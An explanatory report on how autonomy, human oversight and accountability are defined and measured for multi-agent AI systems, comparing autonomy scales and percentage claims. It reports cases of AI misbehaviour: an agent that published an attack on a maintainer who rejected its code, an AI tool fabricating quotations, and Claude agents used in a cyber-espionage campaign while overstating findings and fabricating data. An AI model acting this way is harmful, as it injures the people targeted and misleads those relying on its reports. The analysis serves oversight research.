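# Defining and Measuring Human Oversight and Autonomy in Multi-Agent AI Systems

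## What do autonomy, oversight and accountability mean for groups of AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model, usually a large language model, and uses tools to take actions such as searching the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages, share work or give each other tasks. The companies and researchers who build these systems often claim that the agents did most of a job without people, or that every action can be traced to someone responsible. The meaning of these claims depends on terms like autonomy, oversight and accountability, which people use in different ways.

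In an invented example, a person asks for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The request comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which uses it as a running example for a single agent. Here, a planner agent splits the request among three worker agents. The first looks for studies, the second finds and analyses employment data, and the third writes the draft. Shortly before the end, the planner pauses and asks the person to confirm the format, bullet points with references. She clicks "approve" and gets her report. In total, the four agents make sixty tool calls, each of which is a request to run a command, query a service or send a message.

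Each agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. The model does the planning, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A turn is everything one agent does before another agent acts. The agents in the invented run take turns, so their calls can be numbered in a single sequence. Products that run workers in parallel leave a less orderly record. The record of a run is called its trace, and it contains the messages, tool calls, results and human inputs. Reid and colleagues define the trace of a whole group as each agent's own record combined with the messages between agents. Without those messages, the trace of the invented run would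 still show the second worker's download, but not the instruction that led to it.

Groups like this were still unusual in ordinary companies in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and agent start-ups, and found that few organisations connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

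Even the word "agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. Because OpenAI's definition includes independence, anyone who uses it to call a product an agent is making a claim about the product's autonomy.

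### Capability, agency and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do when tested. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they treat an agent's tools as the practical limit on that capacity. Here it is more useful to define agency narrowly, as the range of actions the tools allow. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent operates without human involvement. Human involvement means any recorded human act during the run, whether an instruction, an answer, an approval, an interruption or a correction.

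An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background, working through thousands of sums unsupervised. Feng and colleagues contrast it with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback before continuing, which has more agency and less autonomy.

Agency, capability and autonomy can also change independently in the report-writing run. Giving the third worker an email account raises its agency, and using a better model raises capability. Changing one setting so that every call waits for a click lowers autonomy, because the person now approves sixty steps instead of one, though the agents are just as able and have the same tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, makes the same distinction, in that tools define the set of possible actions and autonomy depends on how someone has configured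 the system. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can technically do separately from the autonomy it has permission to use. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, give the extreme cases, a model that reasons well but has no authority to act and a weak model that holds broad credentials.

So a high test score is poor evidence that people weren't involved in the work. Capability and autonomy aren't fully separate, though, because an agent that keeps getting stuck will need help however its developer configured it. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy but argue that it doesn't determine it, since a developer can make even a very capable agent consult someone before each action. They grade autonomy by which of five roles, from operator to observer, the user plays.

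In a group, one agent can supervise another, so how autonomous an agent is can depend on whether the definition counts that supervision. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so the planner is the user of the three workers. Suppose the second worker checks with the planner before every download. By their definition, that worker has an involved user and low autonomy. By the definition in Reid and colleagues, which is based on human intervention, it is highly autonomous, because no person has intervened in its work. Both descriptions are accurate, but only human acts bear on a claim that a group worked without people, so a figure that counts supervision by other agents is the wrong measure for that claim.

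### Approving, watching, absent

Discussions of human control usually place the person in one of three positions. *Four arrangements, one name*, an article by the software vendor Prove AI, reports one version of these positions from a 2026 survey of AI in finance by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. With a human *in* the loop, the AI needs a person's approval. With a human *on* the loop, the AI acts by itself, but a person can step in. With a human *out of* the loop, no person takes part.

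*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture of a person in or on the loop with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent or change it. This distinction falls between two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The levels are only one step apart, but if the person is away, the level 5 system waits and the level 6 system goes ahead.

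The positions apply to individual decisions rather than whole systems. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The report-writing run is just as mixed. The person was a gate for the format. She was a switch for the other decisions if she had the activity log open and a stop button available, and absent from them if she was in a meeting. A company could describe this run as "human in the loop" or "almost fully autonomous" and defend either description.

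A person who is absent during a run may still have shaped it beforehand. Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance, and revising them after seeing how the system behaves, as one form of corrective involvement, and periodic review of logs as another. Advance limits narrow what the agents may do and log review improves the next run, but neither changes a decision as it is being made.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

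Suppose that at call 14 the second worker downloaded an outdated employment table, which made the report's main figure wrong. A human was in the loop, since there would have been no report without her click. But she clicked 40-odd calls after the mistake, when her screen showed a question about bullet points and nothing that gave her reason to doubt the data. She could have held up the report, but she had no realistic chance of correcting it.

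*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "in the loop" invites this kind of confusion because it merges two meanings. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information without expecting you to act on it. In a control loop, such as engineers build for remotely operated machines, instructions sent back to the machine change what it does. The paper proposes asking instead who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that a person who arrives after the consequential change controls nothing. Zhu and Cai point out that having a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control.

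Human oversight is therefore a person's ability to understand what a system is doing and to change or stop it in time, which demands more than involvement. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without exercising judgement is involved but oversees nothing, and this risk grows as prompts become routine. A trained operator who watches closely and could stop the run at any moment, but sees no reason to, is overseeing it, yet may leave no human act in the trace. Counting human acts will miss this watchful restraint, which Baum and Laux consider a large part of effective oversight.

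### Traceability, failure attribution and accountability

After something goes wrong, people want to know what happened, which step caused it, and who is accountable for it. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Traceability means that an outcome can be followed back through the trace to the steps that produced it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also counts the actors, data, model versions and approvals behind the outcome as part of what must be traceable. In groups of agents, the record is usually incomplete at the point where one agent hands a task to another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's request, so an investigator can identify the agent that made the call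 but not the one that delegated the task.

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines this formally. The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if correcting agent *i*'s action at step *t*, then letting the run continue from there, turns the failure into a success. If several pairs qualify, the convention is to take the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps this definition and distinguishes the decisive step from the step at which the failure becomes visible, which may come much later.

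In the invented run, the failure appears in the finished report, but a correct download at call 14 would have prevented it, so the test picks out the second worker unless an earlier error was also decisive. The planner may not have specified in its instruction at call 3 which year's data to use. If that omission is an error, and a better instruction would have saved the report, then the earliest decisive error is the planner's. The answer depends on what counts as a mistake and on a rerun that usually nobody has carried out. Reid and colleagues add that some failures have no single origin because they arise from the interaction between agents, not from any one of them.

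Accountability requires an identifiable person or organisation who must answer for the outcome and can face consequences, so correctly attributing an outcome to a piece of software isn't enough. Shi and DiFranzo, following a 2007 definition by Bovens, describe accountability as answering to a forum that can question, judge and require correction. A log may be evidence for such a forum but can't replace it. Shi and DiFranzo also examined which accountability mechanisms were publicly visible in 63 research papers and technical or governance documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but a way for users or affected people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. They chose documents with plenty of operating detail, so a lack of detail doesn't explain the gap, although companies may have controls that they don't publish.

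A case from February 2026, involving one agent rather than a group, shows that people can trace an agent's actions in detail and still have little remedy for them. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an account run by an AI agent. As Willison (2026) recorded at the time, the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's public activity, which ran for 59 hours without a long break and included publishing the attack eight hours in. The public acts could be traced step by step to one account, and he put the data online for anyone to download.

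Nobody had claimed that account until its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. He said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and that his messages to the agent were usually five or ten words long. The private messages that could confirm this are not public. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. The agent's acts were on record, but it was uncertain whether anyone had directed them. Shambaugh could not hold anyone accountable because he could not identify the person responsible.

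In a contrasting case from the same affair, an Ars Technica reporter covering the story used AI that fabricated quotations from Shambaugh. According to The Shamblog, the publication admitted this, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. It was clear who was accountable without a log of the AI tool's steps. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* holds that accountability ultimately depends on traceability. That seems right for a disputed chain of agents, but when a named organisation accepts responsibility for whatever its tools produce, there can be considerable accountability without a record of their steps.

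### Simulation and deployment

A simulation is a run in an environment that its makers can reset, such as copies of websites, invented customers or a virtual town. A deployment acts on live systems and on people who may never have agreed to take part. Zhu and Cai stress that the distinction doesn't depend on how realistic the environment looks, since a vast generated landscape can sit inside a resettable simulator, while one short call to a bank's system moves real money. A run in a "sandbox" can also be a deployment. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected its operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh.

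In a simulation, the person may be simulated too. Feng and colleagues propose testing agents with a standby user and allow another AI agent to fill that role. If the report-writing example were rerun with a model that clicks "approve", the trace would still contain one approval, though no human was involved. Simulating the person is one of the things that can reduce validity, Reid and colleagues' term for how well a test result predicts behaviour in deployment.

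Suppose a company announces that its agents completed 59 of 60 steps without a human. A reader first needs to know what the figure counts, since a download and a decision to publish each count as one step, and "human" might include a model playing the role of one. The reader also needs to know how well the company measured it, including whether the trace recorded every instruction and correction and whether the result holds outside the test. Finally, the reader needs to know who can check the figure, because outsiders have to take the company's word for it if only the company holds the trace.

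## Which scales of autonomy exist, and where do they disagree?

Researchers and companies often rate a system's autonomy as a level on a numbered scale. Dozens of these scales exist, for cars, ships, surgical robots and, more recently, AI agents, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. For example, *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues), a framework for classifying AI systems, contrasts a level 3 car, which needs a human ready to take over, with a level 3 ship, which on one maritime scale does not.

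### The older scales

Numbered levels of automation go back to factories in the 1950s, but most later work builds on the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. Human divers were reaching their limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that would handle one-off underwater jobs alone, so engineers wanted a person and a computer to share control. The scale made automation a matter of degree, with ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, which keeps the human in the loop. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes, which puts the human on the loop. At level 10 the human is out of the loop.

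A single level of autonomy does not describe well a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore give a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For example, a medical scanner could collect and analyse images by itself while a doctor chooses and gives the treatment.

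ALFUS, a 2005 framework for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates a system's independence from a human operator and adds two more axes, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. These axes distinguish a vehicle that crosses an empty car park alone from one that crosses a city alone, though both are equally independent.

### Five roles for the user

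Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role its developer leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request, and takes no action until the user calls for it or approves it | Planning the work; invoking or approving actions |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user | Taking over or handing back work at any point; editing the agent's work; a shared view of progress |
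| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback; pausing the agent and requesting changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approving or rejecting; setting conditions for when the agent must ask |
| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reading activity logs; an emergency off switch |

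Feng and colleagues use a request for a report on generative AI and the US economy to illustrate the user's role at each of their five levels. At L1, an operator does the searching and reading herself, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents at a click. At L2, a collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. At L3, a consultant can tell the agent to leave the data until she has seen its research questions, but she may be unable to take over the work. At L4, an approver supplies a password or agrees to a bullet-point format that the agent has already picked. At L5, an observer receives a finished report. The invented run with its single click on "approve" is therefore at L4, if the four agents count as one system.

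Even at L5, the highest level, Feng and colleagues require one control: the user, who can also read the logs, must be able to stop everything. Some products may lack that control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products and looked for documented controls. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although their agents could run autonomously. The index relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so these four may have undocumented stop controls.

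Feng and colleagues base their five-level scheme on the claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. They illustrate this by changing only the user's role while keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses levels that rise as users provide less input and developers write less of the code. Those two changes don't always happen together, since an agent that writes its own code may still ask permission to run it.

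The five versions of the report are written scenarios rather than experiments. They show that one agent could work at any level, but not that it would work equally well at all of them. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also depends on capability, because it assigns a level according to the least help an agent needs to succeed. An agent with a better model needs less help, so it could score a higher level with no change to its design.

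### Scales built around something else

Lassiter and Bent sort the recent scales by what each one describes. Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence, describes the AI's role. That role rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The two scales share some terms but use them differently. A "consultant" is an AI that a person calls on for help at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but a person whom the AI calls on at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. "Collaborator" is level 3 for Morris and colleagues and level 2 for Feng and colleagues.

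Readers also disagree about how Morris and colleagues relate autonomy to capability. Lassiter and Bent say that the levels rise as AI becomes more capable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, says the scale treats autonomy as a separate choice about deployment. Anthropic's reading has some support in the original abstract, which lists autonomy among "deployment considerations". Both readings can be right if capability limits which levels are workable and the deployer chooses among them.

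*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to describe how much an agent can do without its principal, whoever directs it. At A.0, the system acts only as the principal dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it does everything without oversight or control.

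"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" rates agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, used with tools, both get A.3 for autonomy. AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game, while Claude gets E.3. An agent with an intermediate degree of impact rates E.2 in a simulation and E.4 in the physical world, whatever its autonomy level. A company could therefore report the same autonomy level for a simulated run and a live one, although mistakes in the simulation do no harm. The scheme has three types of environment: simulated, physical, and "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. An agent that moves money through a bank's software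 fits none of them well, since no person mediates the transfer and no physical object moves.

Porter and colleagues object that the A.0 to A.5 scale merges two kinds of independence. A system can need little help and still require someone to watch it, perhaps because the law requires it. They rate independence from intervention and independence from oversight separately, each from 0 to 5. The oversight scale begins with constant monitoring. At level 3 a person assesses the result of each mission, and at level 5 people check the records only after an accident or incident. Six further dimensions cover how loosely people specified the system's task, how well it adapts, the breadth and depth of what it does, and the variety and pace of change in its environment. Six levels on eight dimensions give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different profiles.

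Mirsky proposed another scale in 2025, which gives weight to how well an agent recognises its own limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents in its experiments at L2 on this scale, which goes up to L5, although they send email, run commands and manage files by themselves. To reach L3, an agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human without being told to.

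The OECD's scale has four levels. Systems at the lowest level only make recommendations. The next three levels are low, medium and high autonomy, which correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop.

### One agent on every scale

Suppose one agent writes the economics report alone. It makes the same sixty tool calls, downloads the same outdated employment table without noticing, and pauses once for approval of the format. The user has an activity log and a stop button, and reads the report when it arrives. The placements below apply each scale's published definitions to this agent, and other raters could reasonably disagree with some of the placements.

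| Scale | What it describes | Where the agent falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, person or computer | 5 of 10 for the format, above 6 for everything else |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The same, for each function | High for acquiring, analysing and carrying out; mixed for selecting |
| ALFUS | Mission, environment, independence | High independence, with separate ratings for a long task and the open web |
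| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4 of 5, approver |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4 of 5, expert |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks done without the principal | A.3 of 5 if the format is a critical decision, otherwise A.4 |
| Mirsky | Includes knowing when to hand over | L2 of 5 |
| Porter and colleagues | Intervention and oversight | Intervention 2 of 5, or 1 if the report only informs someone's decision; oversight 3 of 5 |
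| OECD | Whether the system acts without approval | Low for the format, medium for everything else |

Feng and colleagues and Morris and colleagues give similar ratings because both describe much the same arrangement, in which an AI leads and a human gives feedback. The widest gap is between Feng's L4 and Mirsky's L2, and it could widen or narrow as the agent improves. If the agent learned to notice that its data was old and to consult the user, it would move up towards L3 on Mirsky's scale, but the extra consultation would move it down towards L3 on Feng's. Someone who compares two agents by number alone could therefore mistake a safety improvement for a loss of ability, or the reverse.

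Even specialists struggle to convert one scale into another. Staufer and colleagues limit their index to products with at least "intermediate" autonomy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it, and treat that level as equivalent to L2 on Feng's five-level scale. But an agent with intermediate autonomy does most tasks independently and needs input only on critical decisions, which sounds closer to L3, where the agent plans and does most of the work. Unfamiliarity with Feng's scale can't explain the mismatch, because Feng is an author of both the scale and the index.

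The scales also define full autonomy differently, so whether any fully autonomous agent exists depends on the scale. Lassiter and Bent write that none is in operation. Staufer and colleagues rate Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, at L4 to L5, and some business agents at L5 once customers have deployed them. These statements are compatible because Feng's L5 means that the user can only watch the agent and switch it off, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 means that the agent does all tasks with no oversight or control. A company that advertises a "fully autonomous" agent may therefore be correct under one definition and wrong under the other. The argument that nobody should develop such agents is also ambiguous, since customers can already use them under Feng's definition.

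### What a single level hides

Giving an agent one overall level requires a rule for combining its levels in different abilities. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses the lowest, so an agent with Level 3 abilities in running experiments but only Level 2 abilities in reasoning and forming hypotheses is a Level 2 agent. This rule makes it hard for a developer to exaggerate. But it can mislead as a guide to risk, because an unsupervised mistake with laboratory equipment may do the most damage, and the overall rating hides the agent's higher level there. Porter and colleagues similarly complain that low levels can make a system look safer than it is. They also note that the name "Autopilot" for a level 2 car led users to think the system was safer than they had reason to believe.

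Scales that assign a single level survive because they are easy to use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng's five levels and points to driving automation as proof that a simple scale can anchor regulation and industry practice. Eight separate ratings are harder to write into a rule, and it is unclear how consistently people would assign them. Porter and colleagues had sixteen people try their framework to learn whether it was usable and useful, not whether two raters would give the same system the same profile.

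A level can also change during a run. Suppose the user approves each of the first thirty calls and then turns on automatic approval. The first thirty calls resemble L1, and the rest come close to L5. An average of L3 would wrongly suggest that the user gave expert advice throughout. Staufer and colleagues account for variation by reporting ranges, such as L2 to L4 for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A single chat product can go from L1 in ordinary conversation to between L3 and L5 during extended research. These ranges describe the products fairly, but they are too wide to support a claim about any particular run. To support such a claim, a company would have to state the level for each stretch of work or each type of decision.

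An agent's level of autonomy can change greatly between setup and use. Staufer and colleagues put HubSpot's Breeze, a service for building business agents, at L1 to L3 while a customer is building an agent, because the customer fills in templates and makes most of the choices. After deployment, a change in a database can trigger the agent automatically, and it runs at L5. Actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it.

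### A design choice or a property of a deployment?

Cases like Breeze make it harder to say what determines autonomy. Feng and colleagues attribute it to the design. Anthropic writes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and that it emerges in a deployment from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises the model and the product's design.

Anthropic's evidence comes largely from Claude Code, its coding agent. Users have to approve every action by default but can switch to automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the rate was above 40%. Both groups had the same product with the same defaults, yet they were playing different roles. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets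 this as a shift from approving steps to monitoring the work, although it acknowledges that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks.

A user who approves nothing in advance, but watches the screen and steps in when something looks wrong, doesn't fit well into any of the five roles. She isn't an approver, and she isn't an observer because Feng's observer can't give any input. She can step in at any moment, like the collaborator at L2, but the agent does nearly all the planning and work, as it would at L4 or L5. Feng and colleagues order the roles on a single scale from more user control to less, which can't show that this user has given up approvals while making more use of her ability to interrupt.

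Rating the design still has advantages. A buyer or regulator can examine a design before anyone uses the product, and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) even proposes scoring autonomy from the code that runs an agent. Autonomy in use can be measured only afterwards, and often only by the company that holds the data. It also changes when the users change. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests this is one reason the longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter. A product could seem to become less autonomous just because many beginners had signed up.

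The two sides mostly agree on capability. Before that decline, the longest stretches of work in Claude Code had grown steadily over several months instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause. This supports Feng's separation of autonomy from capability, but it also implies that users have some of the influence over autonomy that Feng and colleagues attribute to developers.

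The disagreement matters less once it is clear whether a claim is about a design or a particular run. A design can limit the levels of autonomy that are possible in a run. If a product has no setting that skips approval, every run will contain approvals, although a user could still write a script to click the button. If it has such a setting, the design allows a range of levels, and the one that applies depends on the user's choices. A company that says its agents finished a particular job without people needs evidence from that run. A promise that an agent will always ask before spending money is a claim about the design, and even a long record of runs in which the agent asked can't prove that it always will.

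### When the user is another AI

In a multi-agent system, an agent may get most of its instructions from other agents. Under the definition Feng and colleagues use, those other agents are its users. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the specialist's user. If the specialist replies with questions, the chatbot is still the user because it made the request.

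This definition makes sense for engineers. Someone who connects agents from several developers needs to know whether each one will wait for orders, ask questions or carry on alone, regardless of who it is interacting with. Feng and colleagues argue that in a group of only L1 agents, every member would wait for instructions, while L5 agents might communicate so little that the group would be hard to steer, debug and audit. They expect a mix of levels, or many L2 agents, to be more useful, but they don't test this.

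The definition misleads people who read the levels as facts about human control. In the original group, if the planner must approve every download, calculation and paragraph before a worker proceeds, all three workers are at L1, the lowest level, because they constantly consult their user, the planner. If the planner also stops asking about the format, the person sends her request and hears nothing until the report arrives. A safety document could then state that three of the four agents operate at L1, which would be accurate by Feng's definition even though no human has taken part since the request.

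Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the same gap, since they accept that the principal may sometimes be another AI system. Porter and colleagues, Anthropic, and Reid and colleagues avoid it by referring specifically to humans.

It would be convenient to calculate a group's level from the levels of its members, perhaps by taking the average or the highest. Two versions of the report-writing group show why this fails:

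- **Version A:** The person directs every step the planner takes. The three workers carry out their assignments without consulting the planner. The planner is at L1 and the workers are at L5.
- **Version B:** The planner works without consulting the person. It directs every step of one worker, and the other two work without consulting it. One worker is at L1, and the planner and the other two workers are at L5.

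The groups in versions A and B each have one member at L1 and three at L5. A person controlled every assignment in version A, while nobody was involved in version B after the initial request. Any formula that uses only the list of levels must give both groups the same result, so no such formula can measure human involvement.

Recording whether each agent's user is a human would distinguish these two groups but wouldn't show how much a human controlled. If the planner in version A made six of the sixty calls, the person directed those six and the workers made the other 54 on their own. Those six may have mattered most because they set the assignments, or a worker may have made the decisive choice later when it picked a dataset. Judging that requires knowing how work passed between the agents and which decisions the person could affect.

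The alternative is to treat the whole group as one system and rate the role of the people outside it. This makes the original run L4 and version B L5, and it is the right kind of rating for a claim that a group worked without people. However, it leaves out what happened inside the group. The L4 rating reflects one approval of a format, and it would be the same whether or not anyone had checked the employment table. Rating each agent in advance would not fill this gap either. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that cap the level at which an agent may operate, but if each agent's named user is another agent, every agent in a group could hold a valid L1 certificate without a human directing any of them.

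## What does a share of work done without human involvement measure?

Claims about autonomy often give a percentage instead of a level. A much-quoted percentage comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a web post about hackers who used groups of Claude Code agents against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It wrote that AI performed "80-90% of the campaign", with human intervention at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

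### What did Anthropic count?

Anthropic worded the claim in several ways. The post refers to the campaign as a whole, but in Anthropic's full report the AI carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" or, a few pages later, of "all tactical work". People chose the targets, approved each escalation and decided which data to take, which Anthropic describes as strategic roles. If strategic decisions aren't tactical work, the total excludes them, and AI could have done nearly all the tactical work while people made all the strategic decisions. But Anthropic also puts the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort". That is exactly what remains after 80 to 90%, so the two estimates are consistent only if tactical work and total effort are the same thing. Press coverage dropped the word "tactical". Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*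 (2025) describes hackers who automated "up to 90 percent of the work".

Anthropic gave no unit or formula for its 80 to 90% figure. It inferred the share from the speed of the operation, the number of requests to the AI and the pattern of activity. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote thousands *per second* in its post and corrected it the next day.) Nobody can approve several requests a second, so the speed is good evidence that people weren't approving each one. But it is weak evidence for the specific figure, because the hackers could have redirected the agents every few minutes without slowing the requests in between.

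Two example timelines in the full report allow a rough check of Anthropic's estimate. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of each pair of ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time, well below the estimated 10 to 20%. The timelines leave out the choice of targets, so they don't contradict the estimate, but they suggest that Anthropic didn't base it on working time alone.

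The figure of "4-6" human decisions is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and, apparently, for the attack on each target. If each of thirty targets had needed four to six decisions, people would have made 120 to 180, thirty times as many as if the figure covered the whole operation. The true total was probably lower, since most of the attacks failed and some may have ended early.

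Anthropic could see only how the hackers used Claude, so its data would omit any planning, programming or checking they did elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", and the hackers could not rely on any result without validating it, so they may have done a lot of checking. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they can also inflate the percentage of work attributed to AI. If each request is a unit of work, a fabricated result counts as work that AI did alone, even if a person then spent an hour discovering that it was false.

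Security researchers outside the company had other doubts. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the hackers weren't doing anything new. Ars Technica asked what use it was to remove people if so few attacks succeeded. Only Tentler's objection challenges the share itself, since an attack can run without people even if it is unoriginal and unsuccessful. He based his objection on experience with the models of 2025, which were much weaker than today's, and not on data from the campaign. Anthropic published no records that critics could use to recalculate the figure.

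### A formula for the autonomy share

The general formula for an autonomy share is:

S = 1 − Σwᵢhᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here *i* is a unit of work, such as a tool call, a decision or a minute. The value of hᵢ is 1 if a human was involved in that unit and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is how much the unit counts towards the total. The fraction is the share of the work that involved a human, and S is the rest. If all units have the same weight, S is the proportion of units with no human involvement.

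Suppose a group of agents spends 300 minutes tidying a company's customer database. The agents make 1,000 tool calls, and people are involved in six of them. The run has 40 decision points, where more than one choice is reasonable, and people decide six. People are active for 30 of the 300 minutes. The agents take four irreversible actions, such as deleting old records or emailing customers, and people approve three of them.

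| Unit of work | Total | With human involvement | Autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000 | 6 | 99.4% |
| Minutes | 300 | 30 | 90% |
| Decision points | 40 | 6 | 85% |
| Irreversible actions | 4 | 3 | 25% |

All four figures are correct, so the company could accurately tell investors that its agents are 99.4% autonomous and tell a regulator that people approve 75% of irreversible actions.

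Suppose the agents make twice as many routine calls, perhaps because they look up every record twice. The 994 calls that nobody touched become 1,988, and the share rises to about 99.7% (1 − 6/1,994), even though people do the same work as before. A share of tool calls therefore depends on how many calls the software splits the work into, and a developer can raise it by making the agents less efficient.

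Decision points are harder to inflate like this, but somebody has to judge what counts as a decision point. A strict rater might find 25 in the same run, while a more generous rater might find 60. If both lists include the six that people settled, the share settled without human involvement is 76% for the first rater and 90% for the second.

Weights can make some units count more than others. Suppose the 1,000 calls include the four irreversible actions, and the six calls that people touched include the three irreversible actions they approved. If an irreversible action counts as much as ten ordinary calls, the share done without human involvement is 96.8%. If it counts as much as 100, the share is 78.3%, and at 1,000 it is 39.9%. As the weight grows, the share approaches 25%, the figure for irreversible actions alone. Measurement cannot determine the correct weight, because the weight expresses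 how much worse a mistake would be in one place than in another.

Real figures vary just as much with the unit. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) compares use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with use of the ChatGPT chatbot. Codex accounted for 63% of output at organisations when measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Only around 17% of active users at organisations outside OpenAI used it, and a few heavy users explain the gap. Among OpenAI's own employees, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens. This figure compares two AI products and includes no human work in the total, so it doesn't measure the share of work done without human involvement.

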